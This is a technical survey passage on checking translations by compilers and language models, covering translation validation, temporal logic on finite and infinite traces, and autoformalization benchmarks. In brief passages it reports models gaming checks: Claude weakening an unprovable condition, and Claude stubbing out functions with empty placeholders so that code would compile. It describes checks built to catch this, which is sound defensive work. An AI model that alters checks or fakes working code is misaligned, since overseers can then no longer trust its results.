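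All the functions covered by the earlier C proofs passed at GCC's first optimization level, which produces a kernel 15–20% slower than the usual second level does. At the second level, the tools handled most functions without loops. The comparison leaves out hand-written assembly and direct hardware access. The team also had to adjust some data structures in the kernel source. Because the original result relied on highly optimized solvers, *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) set out to repeat it with more dependable tools. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness*, a later toolchain supports 64-bit RISC-V processors.

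### Putting a checker behind a language model

A verified validator's guarantee depends only on the source and the output, so it holds even if the translator is random, changes every week or follows no rules that anyone can write down. The scheme is therefore well suited to language models, as long as both languages have a formal semantics. English does not have one.

A checker that decides whether to accept a model's output also has to be stricter than a tool for finding bugs. Alive2 avoids false alarms by not reporting a violation when its counterexample depends on a feature it doesn't fully model. That suits compiler developers, who would soon ignore a tool that raised them often. But a checker that controls acceptance should reject the output whenever it can't reach a decision.

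Retrying makes the checker's mistakes matter more. Suppose a model gets 10% of its attempts right and keeps trying until one passes. The checker accepts every correct attempt and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 correct and 9 wrong ones would pass, so about 8% of the accepted translations would be wrong. If the model got 90% right, the figure would be about 0.1%.

Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, used Alive2 to check the output of a fine-tuned Code LLaMA model. The model rewrote code to delay computing a function's argument until the function needs it, which saves time if the function often doesn't need it. It learned from the output of Wyvern, a conventional optimizer. When Alive2 or the compiler rejected a rewrite, the system returned the error to the model for another attempt.

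In tests on programs from a collection of more than 8,000 functions, 19 programs failed the first check. All 19 passed after 2 to 9 rounds of correction, 5.3 on average. However, 17 had only syntax errors, which any compiler would catch, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well Alive2 rejects plausible rewrites with the wrong meaning.

The accepted programs took 97% longer to run on average than Wyvern's, and only 9.8% of the benchmarks ran as fast or faster. The model usually rewrote fewer functions than Wyvern did. Validation doesn't penalize this, because an unchanged function always passes. Singh and colleagues say their system guarantees equivalence, but Alive2 checks loops only up to a bound. Delaying an argument also normally changes both a function and its callers, and Alive2's documentation warns about this kind of optimization.

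### Specifications that leave the model no choice

A language model can also write a whole program from a formal specification. Refinement lets the model make any choice that the specification leaves open, including harmful ones, such as making a refund reply depend on the fraud list. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) prevents this by requiring the specification to determine every output. In its language, a programmer writes only constraints. For example, the largest number in a list is specified as a number r that is in the list and at least as large as every element.

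Let pre(x) be the condition on the input and q(x, o) the relation that the constraints define between input x and output o. The model has to prove two facts about the specification:

- **Unambiguity:** pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂
- **Existence:** pre(x) ⇒ there is an o with q(x, o)

Without the second constraint on r, r could be either 1 or 2 for the list [1, 2], and the proof of unambiguity would fail. The existence requirement, which is the feasibility test from the refinement calculus, rules out contradictory specifications. The model must also write the program and prove that the program's output satisfies q. Djinnlang therefore works like a certifying compiler whose proof covers the full input–output behaviour instead of a general property such as memory safety.

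An ordinary program translates the specification into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and leaves gaps for the model to fill with code and proofs. Before accepting the result, the program translates the specification again, checks that every statement to be proved is still there word for word, and searches for commands that would let the model assume what it should prove. These checks block the kind of change Claude made in the CertiCoq project, when it weakened a condition it couldn't prove.

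Henniger and colleagues gave two models specifications for a Sudoku solver, a compression program and an interpreter for a small programming language. Both models completed all 256 proof obligations. Claude Fable 5.1 took about 21 hours at an estimated cost of $1,026, and GPT 6 Astra took 33 minutes at an estimated cost of $47. These figures include one round of optimization. GPT 6 Astra also completed the 2,106 obligations for Djinnlang's own translator. Failed proofs exposed four mistakes in the translator's specification while it was still a draft.

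The proofs don't cover speed or memory use, so they don't rule out timing leaks. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, Claude's optimized solver took 0.13 seconds and GPT 6 Astra's took 47.8 seconds. GPT 6 Astra's first compression program was proved correct, yet it crashed on all three large inputs because it ran out of stack space. Djinnlang also doesn't support concurrent programs. When a model finds no proof, the programmer may not know whether the specification is impossible or the proof is just difficult.

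### What a test suite can show

Most large translations by language models rely on tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The translation of 535,496 lines took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons the changes were wrong.

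Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. They contain about a million assertions. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and the tests later passed on all six platforms. By July, Willison (2026) had found the Rust version inside the released version of Claude Code.

The reviewers caught bugs in plausible-looking code that the Rust compiler had accepted. In one, the program handed a block of memory to a library that would use it later, then freed the block immediately. When told to make the code compile, Claude at one point replaced functions with empty placeholders, and Sumner had to change the instructions to stop this.

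A passing test shows only that the translation worked for the inputs tested. For example, a compiler might rewrite x + 1 > x as true. For 32-bit numbers that wrap around, this is wrong only when x is the largest of about 4.3 billion values, so a million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding the error. A careful tester would try that value, but only if they thought of overflow. Such gaps also occur in practice. LLVM's own tests rarely fail on the main development version, yet Alive2 found violations when it checked the same functions for all inputs within its bounds.

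Tests also can't show that R2 was violated unless R2 has a deadline, and a suite that checks one conversation at a time would miss a violation of R3.

Tests can still reveal problems that a validator can't detect, because they run the actual program on a real operating system. Bun's suite includes checks for memory leaks and behaviour under heavy load. Tests also don't require formal semantics for Zig or Rust. Completely validating a program of Bun's size would go far beyond what Alive2 achieved on SQLite, where it proved only 19% of the changed functions correct.

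## Comparing specifications written in different languages

A validator such as Alive2 compares two programs in one language. Someone who rewrites a specification in another language wants a similar check, which involves four questions that are easy to confuse:

- **Expressiveness:** can the target language state the constraint at all?
- **Equivalence:** do two given texts allow exactly the same behaviours?
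- **Implication:** does one text allow only behaviours that the other also allows?
- **Decidability:** can a program always settle equivalence and implication, and at what cost?

Someone can write the wrong formula in a language that is able to state the constraint. Two texts can also be equivalent even though no program can detect every such equivalence. LTL, the temporal logic used for R1 and R2, is a good place to start because logicians have answered all four questions for it.

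### What LTL can express

LTL has the same expressive power as first-order logic over infinite sequences, a result that *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) credits to Kamp (1968). First-order formulas can quantify over individual moments ("at every moment", "at some later moment") but not over sets of moments ("there is a set of moments such that").

No LTL formula expresses the rule "a backup runs at every even-numbered moment", which leaves the odd moments open. A machine with two states can check it. The obvious translation, backup ∧ G (backup → X X backup), is sound but not complete, because a single extra backup at moment 3 would require others at moments 5, 7, 9 and so on. When the target language can't express a constraint, any translation will be too strict or too loose somewhere.

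### Turning a formula into an automaton

Tools usually compare LTL formulas by translating them into automata. A *Büchi automaton* is a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one moment at a time. It accepts an infinite trace if it can visit an accepting state infinitely often.

In *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018) build automata by working out what remains to be satisfied after each moment. For R2, which is G (request → F answer), the remainder after a moment with a request and no answer is F answer ∧ R2, so the agent owes an answer and the rule still applies. Once the answer arrives, only R2 remains. No other remainder can arise, so the automaton needs only two states, "nothing owed" and "answer owed". It accepts a trace if it is in "nothing owed" infinitely often. If the agent never answers a request, the automaton stays in "answer owed"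 forever and rejects the trace.

Two specifications can have automata with the same states and transitions and still differ in meaning. In both ¬pay U approve (strong until) and ¬pay W approve (weak until), an approval makes the formula true, a large payment without approval makes it false, and any other moment leaves it unchanged. The automata differ only in whether they accept waiting forever, which strong until rejects and weak until allows.

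Esparza and colleagues show how a translator could produce the wrong automaton. One of their constructions works for a class of formulas that includes FG (a W b ∨ c). Applied to FG (a U b ∨ c), which is outside the class, the construction produces the same automaton as for the first formula. That automaton accepts a trace in which a holds forever and b and c never do, although the second formula forbids it.

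Automata can also become very large. For a formula with n subformulas of the relevant kind, Esparza and colleagues bound the number of different remainders by 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4.3 billion for n = 5. Their nondeterministic automata, which can guess what will happen later, need only exponentially many states. No translation can improve on either growth rate in the worst case. Ordinary rules often need far fewer states. R2 has four such subformulas, so the bound is 65,536 states, but two are enough.

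Some families of formulas are hard to translate. *LTL to Büchi Automata Translation* (2012) tested translators on formulas that grow with a parameter n. On one family, neither SPOT nor LTL3BA got past n = 20 within an hour.

### Deciding whether one formula implies another

A formula φ implies a formula ψ exactly when no trace satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ. A program can therefore build the automaton for φ ∧ ¬ψ and look for a loop that is reachable from the start and passes through an accepting state. If no such loop exists, the implication holds. Otherwise, following the path to the loop and then repeating the loop forever gives a counterexample.

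Suppose S is the original formula and T its translation. The translation is sound if no trace satisfies T ∧ ¬S, and complete if no trace satisfies S ∧ ¬T. Equivalence requires both. For R1 and its faulty version with the strong until, the soundness check passes but the completeness check fails. It finds a trace with no approval and no large payment, as when the customer gets $40 without a manager's involvement, and the shop can use that trace to see what is wrong.

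Bauer and Haslum note in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* that deciding whether an LTL formula has any satisfying trace is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether two formulas are equivalent is equally hard, because a formula has no satisfying trace exactly when it is equivalent to "false". PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the input, but no known algorithm solves them in polynomial time. Satisfiability becomes NP-complete for finite traces of bounded length, according to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026). However, if a bounded search finds no difference between two formulas, a longer trace might still reveal one.

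These results hold for formulas about a fixed list of events, such as those concerning one refund request. A single formula about every customer needs variables that range over customers. First-order temporal logic has such variables, but no program can decide equivalence for every pair of its formulas. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) therefore looks for restricted fragments in which a program can decide equivalence, and designers of policy languages such as Cedar limit what users can write for the same reason.

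### Checking the translator

An error in the translation to automata would make every comparison based on it unreliable. One way to check for errors is to translate φ with one translator and ¬φ with another. If both translators are correct, the two automata have no trace in common. Another way is to prove one translator correct and compare others with it.

*Formally Verifying a Transformation from MLTL Formulas to Regular Expressions* (Wang, Kosaian and Rozier, 2025) takes the second route. Mission-time LTL (MLTL) puts time limits on its operators, so F with the limits [0,2] means "at moment 0, 1 or 2". A tool called WEST translates MLTL formulas into patterns made of 1 (true), 0 (false) and S (either). For "answer within moments 0 to 2", the patterns are 1,S,S; S,1,S; and S,S,1.

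The proof, about 7,400 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, shows that a sufficiently long trace satisfies the formula exactly when it matches one of the patterns. Wang and colleagues then generated a program from the verified algorithm and compared it with two handwritten versions of WEST on 1,662 formulas, chosen to cover every combination of operators.

The verified program and the faster handwritten version gave identical patterns for 1,547 formulas. Different patterns can have the same meaning, so the team also wrote an equivalence checker and proved that any two sets of patterns it accepts as equivalent match exactly the same traces. It confirmed all but four cases, which timed out after four hours. An older, unproved checker confirmed those four. The only mismatches came from patterns that one program had padded with extra S's at the end, which don't change the meaning.

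The comparison found no bugs in WEST. It does not cover the script that reads the formulas, which has not been proved correct, and it relies on Isabelle's code generator, which is not yet fully verified. The formal proof revealed an assumption about the number of variables that was implicit in the original proof.

### "Always eventually" on a finite trace

LTL describes infinite traces, but logs and test runs end, so many tools use LTLf, which has the same grammar but describes finite traces. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, presents the two definitions side by side. They differ in that LTLf operators refer only to moments within the finite trace.

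This changes the meaning of G F p, or "always eventually p". On an infinite trace, p must hold infinitely often. On a finite trace, F p must hold at every moment, including the last. No moment comes after the last one, so p must hold there. Conversely, if p holds at the last moment, then F p holds at every moment. On a finite trace, G F p therefore means only that p holds at the end. The same reasoning applies to F G p:

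| Formula | On an infinite trace | On a finite trace |
|---|---|---|
| G F p | p holds infinitely often | p holds at the last moment |
| F G p | from some moment on, p always holds | p holds at the last moment |

A trace on which p alternates between true and false forever satisfies the first formula but not the second. The two formulas are equivalent on finite traces.

Suppose the shop wants its queue of unanswered requests to be empty repeatedly, and writes G F empty. If a tool applies the finite-trace definition to the unchanged formula and checks one day's log, it rejects a day when the agent cleared the queue fifty times but a request arrived just before midnight. It accepts a day when customers waited until 11:59 p.m. for an answer.

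"Green is on in the final state" has no LTL translation, because an infinite trace has no final state. In the survey by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, six of the students' answers were F G green, which is correct only in LTLf. Researchers at a symposium on finite-trace logics, and some people who answered later, got 34% of their formulas wrong, though many were working under time pressure.

Laws for simplifying formulas can also fail. In LTL, ¬X a ("not next a") and X ¬a ("next not a") are equivalent. At the end of a finite trace there is no next moment, so X a and X ¬a are both false, and ¬X a is true. A program that simplifies LTLf formulas with LTL's laws can therefore change what they mean. Some equivalences, such as that between F a ∨ F b and F (a ∨ b), hold on both finite and infinite traces.

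There are also other ways to read a formula on a finite trace besides LTLf. Bauer and Haslum study a definition that repeats the last state forever, which keeps all of LTL's laws. Under this definition, G (green → X green) accepts a trace that stays green to the end, while LTLf rejects it because the last green moment has no successor. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) describes a third definition, meant for systems that are still running, in which a formula is true, false or unknown. R1 is false after an unapproved large payment, true after an approval and unknown before either. G F p stays unknown forever because any finite beginning can continue in a way that satisfies it or in a way that violates it. *A Tableau Construction for Finite Linear-Time Temporal Logic* (2019) proves that LTLf and a variant called Finite LTL differ in expressive power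 even though they have the same grammar.

There are exact ways to move between finite and infinite traces. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* does it by stating which finite beginnings of an infinite trace must have a given finite-trace property. If the property is "p holds at the last moment", the four options are:

| Beginnings that must have the property | Meaning on the infinite trace |
|---|---|
| All | p always holds |
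| At least one | p eventually holds |
| Infinitely many | p holds infinitely often |
| All but finitely many | from some moment on, p always holds |

In the other direction, one can represent a finite trace as an infinite one by adding an event that marks its end. Adapting an example from Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, the LTL version of the finite-trace formula G F p is

¬end ∧ F end ∧ G (end → G end) ∧ G (end ∨ F (p ∧ ¬end)).

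The first three parts require the trace to have at least one moment before the end, to reach the end, and to stay ended. The last part requires that, at every moment before the end, p holds either then or at a later moment before the end.

### Matching different vocabularies

The translated formula includes an event, *end*, that the original does not. Comparing their sets of traces therefore requires a rule for converting traces of one kind into the other.

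The theory of *institutions*, introduced by Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall, gives a general condition for such rules. An institution describes a logic by its vocabularies, sentences, models (the things that sentences are true or false of, here traces) and definition of truth. *Building Specifications in the Event-B Institution* (2021) gives the theory's maxim as "Truth is invariant under change of notation". *Introducing H, an institution-based formal specification and verification language* (2019) lists several specification languages that are based on the theory, including CASL and CafeOBJ.

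Suppose the shop's policy uses the events *pay* and *approve*, while its payment system records *transfer*, *signoff* and *login*. Let ρ be the renaming that takes *pay* to *transfer* and *approve* to *signoff*. Sentences go from the policy to the system, so ρ turns ¬pay W approve into ¬transfer W signoff. Models go the other way. To turn a system trace M′ into a policy trace, written M′|ρ, one writes *pay* wherever a *transfer* occurs and *approve* wherever a *signoff* occurs, and ignores logins. The *satisfaction condition* is that for every sentence φ and every model M′,

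M′ ⊨ ρ(φ) if and only if M′|ρ ⊨ φ,

where ⊨ means "satisfies". In words, a system trace satisfies the translated rule exactly when the converted trace satisfies the original rule.

The condition can fail if, for example, the conversion deletes every moment at which only a login occurs. Suppose the system records a transfer, then a login, then a signoff. The sentence "approve holds at the next moment" is true at the start of the shortened policy trace, but its translation is false at the start of the system trace because the next moment there is a login. Replacing the login with an empty moment instead of deleting it fixes the conversion.

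An analogous condition can apply to translations between two logics, and copying the finite-trace formula G F p unchanged into LTL violates it. Converting an infinite trace with an end marker into a finite one means keeping only the moments before the end. For example, p might hold at the first moment of an infinite trace but not at the second, after which *end* and p both hold forever. The finite version has two moments, and p is false at the last, so G F p is false. The copied formula is true on the infinite trace because p holds infinitely often after the end. The longer formula with the marker is false on the infinite trace, which matches the finite result.

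The satisfaction condition can hold even when the renaming is wrong. If ρ mapped *approve* to *login*, the condition would still hold, but the payment system would treat any login as an approval.

### Relations between traces

The satisfaction condition above gives each target trace a single source trace, which isn't always possible for compiled programs. For example, the target machine may run out of memory, which never happens in the source language, and the interrupted run could be the beginning of many source runs.

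Abate and colleagues therefore use a relation, written s ~ t, between source traces s and target traces t. A compiler is correct for this relation if, for every trace t of the compiled program, the source program has some trace s with s ~ t. The relation determines two ways of translating constraints:

- **From source to target:** τ(P) contains every t for which some s with s ~ t is in P.
- **From target to source:** σ(Q) contains every s for which all t with s ~ t are in Q.

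When the source program satisfies P, τ(P) is the strongest guarantee for the compiled program. To ensure that the compiled program satisfies Q, it is enough to prove that the source program satisfies σ(Q), the weakest constraint that guarantees Q.

Abate and colleagues prove that a compiler is correct for the relation exactly when it meets all guarantees of the first kind, and that the same holds for the second kind. If the compiler is correct, every trace t of the compiled program is related to some trace s of the source program. If s is in P, then t is in τ(P) by definition. If s is in σ(Q), then t is in Q. For the converse, let P be the set of all traces of the source program. The guarantee then places every trace of the compiled program in τ(P), so each is related to a trace of the source program, which is what correctness requires.

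For a target that can run out of memory, s ~ t holds if s and t are equal, or if t is a finite prefix of s followed by the event *out-of-memory*. CakeML's correctness theorem uses this relation. Suppose a refund program's only source trace is request, approve, pay. Then τ gives five target traces: the complete run, and four that stop with *out-of-memory* after zero, one, two or three events.

In one of the five, the program stops after the approval and before the payment. The compiled program may therefore break R4, which requires every approved payment to go out, although the source program satisfies it. No trace in the list breaks R1. The general results are:

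| Constraint | What correct compilation guarantees if the source satisfies it | What to prove about the source so that the target satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| R1: no large payment before approval | R1, though the run may end early | R1 |
| R4: every approved payment goes out | R4, or a run that ends with *out-of-memory* | No manager ever approves a large payment |
| The program never runs out of memory | Nothing | Impossible |

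The entry for R4 in the last column follows from the definition of σ. If a source trace contains an approval, some related target trace runs out of memory immediately after the approval, so σ excludes the source trace. The shop can instead adopt a weaker rule, "the payment goes out or the program runs out of memory", which it can establish by proving R4 about the source. It then needs another way to complete interrupted payments.

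σ maps a rule against running out of memory to the empty set, which no program satisfies. Abate and colleagues point out that this is expected, since the source language does not model running out of memory.

Undefined behaviour is the opposite case, because the source trace ends early and the target may continue in any way. For R1, σ then contains the source traces that satisfy R1 and have no undefined behaviour before the approval. Undefined behaviour after the approval cannot break R1, because nothing after the approval can, but it could still break R4.

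R3 is more fragile. Suppose the agent sends everyone the same reply but loads a large file for customers on the fraud list, and runs out of memory only for them. Each target trace has a related source trace, so the compiler is correct under the relation, but a missing reply reveals that a customer is on the list. Abate and colleagues prove that constraints such as noninterference carry over only in a translated form, which can be weaker than the original.

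### Theorem statements in different proof assistants

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light each have their own language and library, so using a theorem from one in another requires translating it. When a proof assistant accepts a translated statement, it has checked that the statement is well formed, but not that it expresses the same theorem as the original.

Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) measured the difference in *ITPEVAL*. They asked five language models to translate statements among these four systems, with one attempt per translation. GPT-5.5 did best, with the target system accepting 29.1% of its 4,680 translations. They also checked meaning for short competition problems translated into Lean, where the five models together had produced 322 accepted translations.

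The check, called *Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence* (BEq), compares a generated statement G with a reference statement R, an existing Lean version of the same problem. A program first assumes G in Lean and tries to prove R, then assumes R and tries to prove G. The translation passes if both attempts succeed.

If G and R are both provable, each follows from the other, even if one is about prime numbers and the other about triangles, because one can ignore the assumption and prove the conclusion from scratch. BEq therefore restricts proof attempts to a fixed list of simple steps and requires them to use the assumed statement. This tests whether each statement follows easily from the other, which is narrower than logical equivalence. Comparing LTL formulas requires no such restriction, because two formulas are equivalent only if they allow the same traces.

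The check established equivalence for 174 of the 322 accepted translations:

| Model | Accepted by Lean | Shown equivalent | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 62 | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 128 | 62 | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84 | 37 | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 10 | 34.5% |
| All | 322 | 174 | 54.0% |

The percentages don't show which model translates better, because each covers only the problems for which Lean accepted that model's translation, and those problems differ between models. Claude and Qwen each had 62 translations shown equivalent in 948 attempts, but Lean accepted many more of Qwen's other translations.

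The overall figure also does not mean that 46% of the accepted translations changed the theorem. In 132 of the 148 failures, the program found no proof in either direction. In the other 16, it proved the generated statement from the reference but not the reverse, as would be expected if the translation were weaker. These 148 failures include 26 cases in which the program could not extract the statement properly.

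Wu and colleagues describe three of the 16 one-way failures in detail. In one, the reference uses a library function to build a number from its digits, while the translation writes out the sum. In another, the translation combines several assumptions into one. Both pairs are logically equivalent, but the restricted search missed a proof in each case.

The two conclusions in the third example are also equivalent, although Wu and colleagues present the translation as a real weakening. The reference concludes that x − y = 14,238 using integers, while the translation uses natural numbers, for which Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. This definition can change a theorem, since x − y = 0 would hold for x = 3 and y = 5. But a natural-number difference can equal 14,238 only if x exceeds y by 14,238, which is also what the integer version requires. None of the three examples demonstrates a change in meaning.

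Whether a translation passes also depends on the reference it is compared with. One competition problem concerns numbers x, y and z greater than 1, but the Lean reference restricts them to natural numbers. A translation can therefore match the reference and still differ from the original problem.

Lean's logic is too expressive for any program to decide equivalence in every case, so a stronger search would reduce unexplained failures but could not eliminate them. When two LTL formulas differ, the automaton method produces a trace that satisfies only one of them. A failed BEq check produces no such example, so someone still has to read the two statements to judge whether they are equivalent.

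## Translating natural language into formal specifications

BEq and the other checks described so far compare two formal texts. An English requirement has no formal semantics, so the earlier theorems don't apply to its translation. The definitions of sound and complete translation still make sense if ⟦S⟧ is the set of behaviours the requirement's author intends, but no program can check a formula against a set that only the author knows.

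*Autoformalization* is the machine translation of natural language into a formal language. Checking that a translation preserves the original meaning relies on indirect evidence. Proving that a program satisfies the translated specification provides little such evidence, because the specification may be so weak that almost any program would satisfy it.

### Specifications that are too weak

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a requirement to sort a list. Suppose a model translates it as "the output is in increasing order". A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no elements out of order, so a verifier will prove the program correct. The translation left out the condition that the output must contain the same items as the input. The specification is complete but not sound, since it allows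 every correct output but also many wrong ones.

A specification is *vacuous* if a trivial or useless program can meet it. Contradictory assumptions make a specification vacuous. For example, every program satisfies "if the list is both empty and non-empty, the output is sorted". If the contradiction is in the required result instead, the specification is called a *miracle*, and no program can implement it.

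In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often verified programs include a meaningful guarantee about their results. They reproduced an earlier system in which a language model solves a Python problem by first writing a program in Dafny, a language that expresses such guarantees as *ensures* clauses. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they made 1,640 attempts at HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the attempts. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no ensures clause, 3.4% had one that didn't mention any function or predicate from the accompanying specification, and only 1.9% had one that did.

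Dafny had still proved something about these programs, such as that they terminate. The prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original system, contains an example that has test cases instead of an ensures clause. Dafny assumes the test cases are true during verification and leaves them for the running program to check. The result may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model's ability. Vempaty and colleagues also warn that the 1.9% figure doesn't measure vacuity, because a clause can state a meaningful condition without mentioning the specification, and a predicate that a clause does mention may be true of everything.

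The VCG system rejects any program whose ensures clauses don't mention the specification. Even so, 11.5% of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark, as did 14.8% of 1,545 on another. A weak predicate could cause such a failure. If the predicate for "the largest number in the list" accepts any non-negative number, for example, a program can return 0 for [5, 3, 7] and pass verification. Errors in the tests or in the conversion to Rust could also cause failures, and the figures don't separate these causes.

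A more direct test, Post2Exe, turns the postcondition into a program and runs it on outputs known to be right or wrong. Of 1,316 VCG programs that were verified and had passed the hidden tests, only 535 also passed a set of checks that included Post2Exe. A correct program can easily have a specification too weak to catch errors introduced in its next version.

### Comparing a translation with a trusted reference

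If an expert has already formalized the requirement, a proof assistant can check whether a new translation is equivalent to the expert's version. CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems adapted from HumanEval, uses this method. A model reads an English description, writes a specification in Lean and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed all these steps for more than one problem.

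Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested three newer coding agents on the benchmark. They counted a specification as valid if the agent, while trying to prove the equivalence, judged it a defensible reading of the English. They inspected these judgements systematically only for Claude Code. They also ran Claude Code three times and the other agents twice each.

| Agent | Valid specification | Proved equivalent to the reference | All steps completed |
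|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 | 67 | 59 |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 150 | 60 | 56 |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 46 | 35 |

Most of the gap between the first two columns comes from errors in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. In 48 cases the expert made a mistake in writing Lean, most often P ∧ Q where they meant P → Q. For the rule "if the input is valid, the output is its square root", using ∧ in place of → makes the formula false for every invalid input, whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it. In 21 cases the expert had misread the English.

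Writing a program does not reliably expose such errors. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications, and succeeded more often when the error had weakened the specification.

The equivalence test can also succeed for the wrong reason. CLEVER asks for a proof that, for every program f,

(f meets P on every input) ↔ (f meets Q on every input).

Two specifications P and Q are equivalent if every program f that meets one also meets the other. If no program can meet either specification, this is true even when P is about sorting and Q is about prime numbers. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that meets each of them.

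For 13 problems, the reference was sound, but the English also had other defensible readings, and none of Claude's specifications matched the expert's. The readings differed most often in which inputs the rule covers. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list all the admissible readings of 105 problems that had no match in the previous run. Claude wrote 290 specifications, and only 15 matched a reference. An equivalence proof therefore shows agreement with one expert's reading, and a shop formalizing a new refund policy has no expert version to compare with.

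### Voting among translations

Without a reference translation, one can ask a model for many translations, group those that a solver proves equivalent, and keep the largest group. This works well if wrong translations differ from one another. For example, five equivalent correct translations would form the largest group even alongside 25 wrong ones, if no two of the wrong ones were equivalent.

However, models often repeat the same mistake. In the earlier list example from Dai and colleagues (HumanEval/135), one wrong translation appeared 8 times and the correct one 5 times, so voting picks the wrong one. If those proportions reflect the model's general tendencies, taking more samples makes voting more likely to pick the wrong translation.

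Dai and colleagues tested voting on HumanEval+ and on the harder problems of LiveCodeBench. They judged each specification by whether it accepted correct outputs and rejected the outputs of buggy programs. The initial translations included a correct specification for only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Voting accepted a specification for 73% and 49%, so it must have accepted wrong ones for many tasks.

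### Back-translation by a model that has not seen the requirement

One can also translate the formal text back into English and compare the result with the requirement. In claimcheck, a tool by Amster and colleagues, one model describes the formal text without access to the requirement. A second model, the judge, receives only the requirement and this description, and checks whether they state the same guarantee.

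For example, one requirement is for a function that removes the front element of an array *a* and returns the rest as *c*. The Dafny contract requires *c* to equal a[0..a.Length − 1], which leaves out the last element instead. A reader who expects the front element to be removed may overlook this. The describing model was not influenced by that expectation and wrote that *c* contains all elements except the last, so the judge could detect the mismatch.

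Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. They made most of the wrong pairs by changing the formal text of correct ones, for instance by negating a theorem or altering a number. Because a judge could do well on such a test merely by noticing edits, about a third of the pairs contain harmless edits, such as a double negation, and still count as correct.

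Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge. Each score below is the average of the percentage of correct translations that the judge accepted and the percentage of wrong ones that it rejected.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the requirement and the formal text | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
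| Back-translation, and the judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Back-translation, and the judge sees only English | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Hiding the requirement from the describing model helps the judge catch wrong translations. When that model could read the requirement, the judge caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of them, presumably because the descriptions drifted towards the requirement. *AIProver* (2026) describes a similar precaution for an agent that formalizes mathematics. The agent must judge the Lean text before rereading the original, because the original would influence how it reads the Lean.

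Most of claimcheck's improvement comes from accepting more correct translations. Compared with the judge that had the list, it caught slightly more errors in Dafny but fewer in the other three languages. In Lean, it accepted 11.6% of wrong translations, up from 4.1% with that judge. A shop that mainly wants to keep bad rules out of its refund agent might prefer the direct judge for Lean, despite its lower average.

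The benefit is also smaller for stronger judges. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 18.6 to 25.2 points over its plain direct judgement. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored between 91.4 and 94.8 without help, and its scores with back-translation were within a point of those from the direct method with the list. In these comparisons the judge also saw the formal text, so they don't show whether the stricter version would still help a strong judge.

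The evidence is weaker for mistakes that models make on their own. In Isabelle, 92% of the wrong translations are negations of the correct theorem, as are 83% in Rocq, and these are easy to catch. Amster and colleagues also cite Mathesis, an earlier experiment on Lean statements that a model wrote and people labelled. In that experiment, back-translation did worse than a direct judge, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.65 against 0.85.

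Back-translation can miss errors even when the English description is accurate. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a Lean theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals whose back-translation a judge had approved. The theorem was vacuous because its assumptions contradicted each other. An English description can list every assumption correctly without revealing that they can't all hold. The project therefore added a mechanical test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the most likely reason is that the assumptions are contradictory.

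Ambiguous words can also hide an error. Suppose a model translates R1 with the strong until, which wrongly requires an approval to come eventually. An accurate but brief back-translation is "no large payment happens until a manager approves". This matches R1 because the English word "until" leaves open whether the approval has to come.

### Two formal languages that must agree

Dai and colleagues try to stop a model from repeating the same mistake by having it write the specification in two languages with different designs. They accept a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language. They call the languages *contrapuntal*, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies.

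A program builds a new pair of languages for each task:

1. The model writes 10 ordinary translations, called seeds. Some or all may be wrong.
2. The program cuts each seed into fragments in two different ways. Each fragment becomes a building block of one of the languages.
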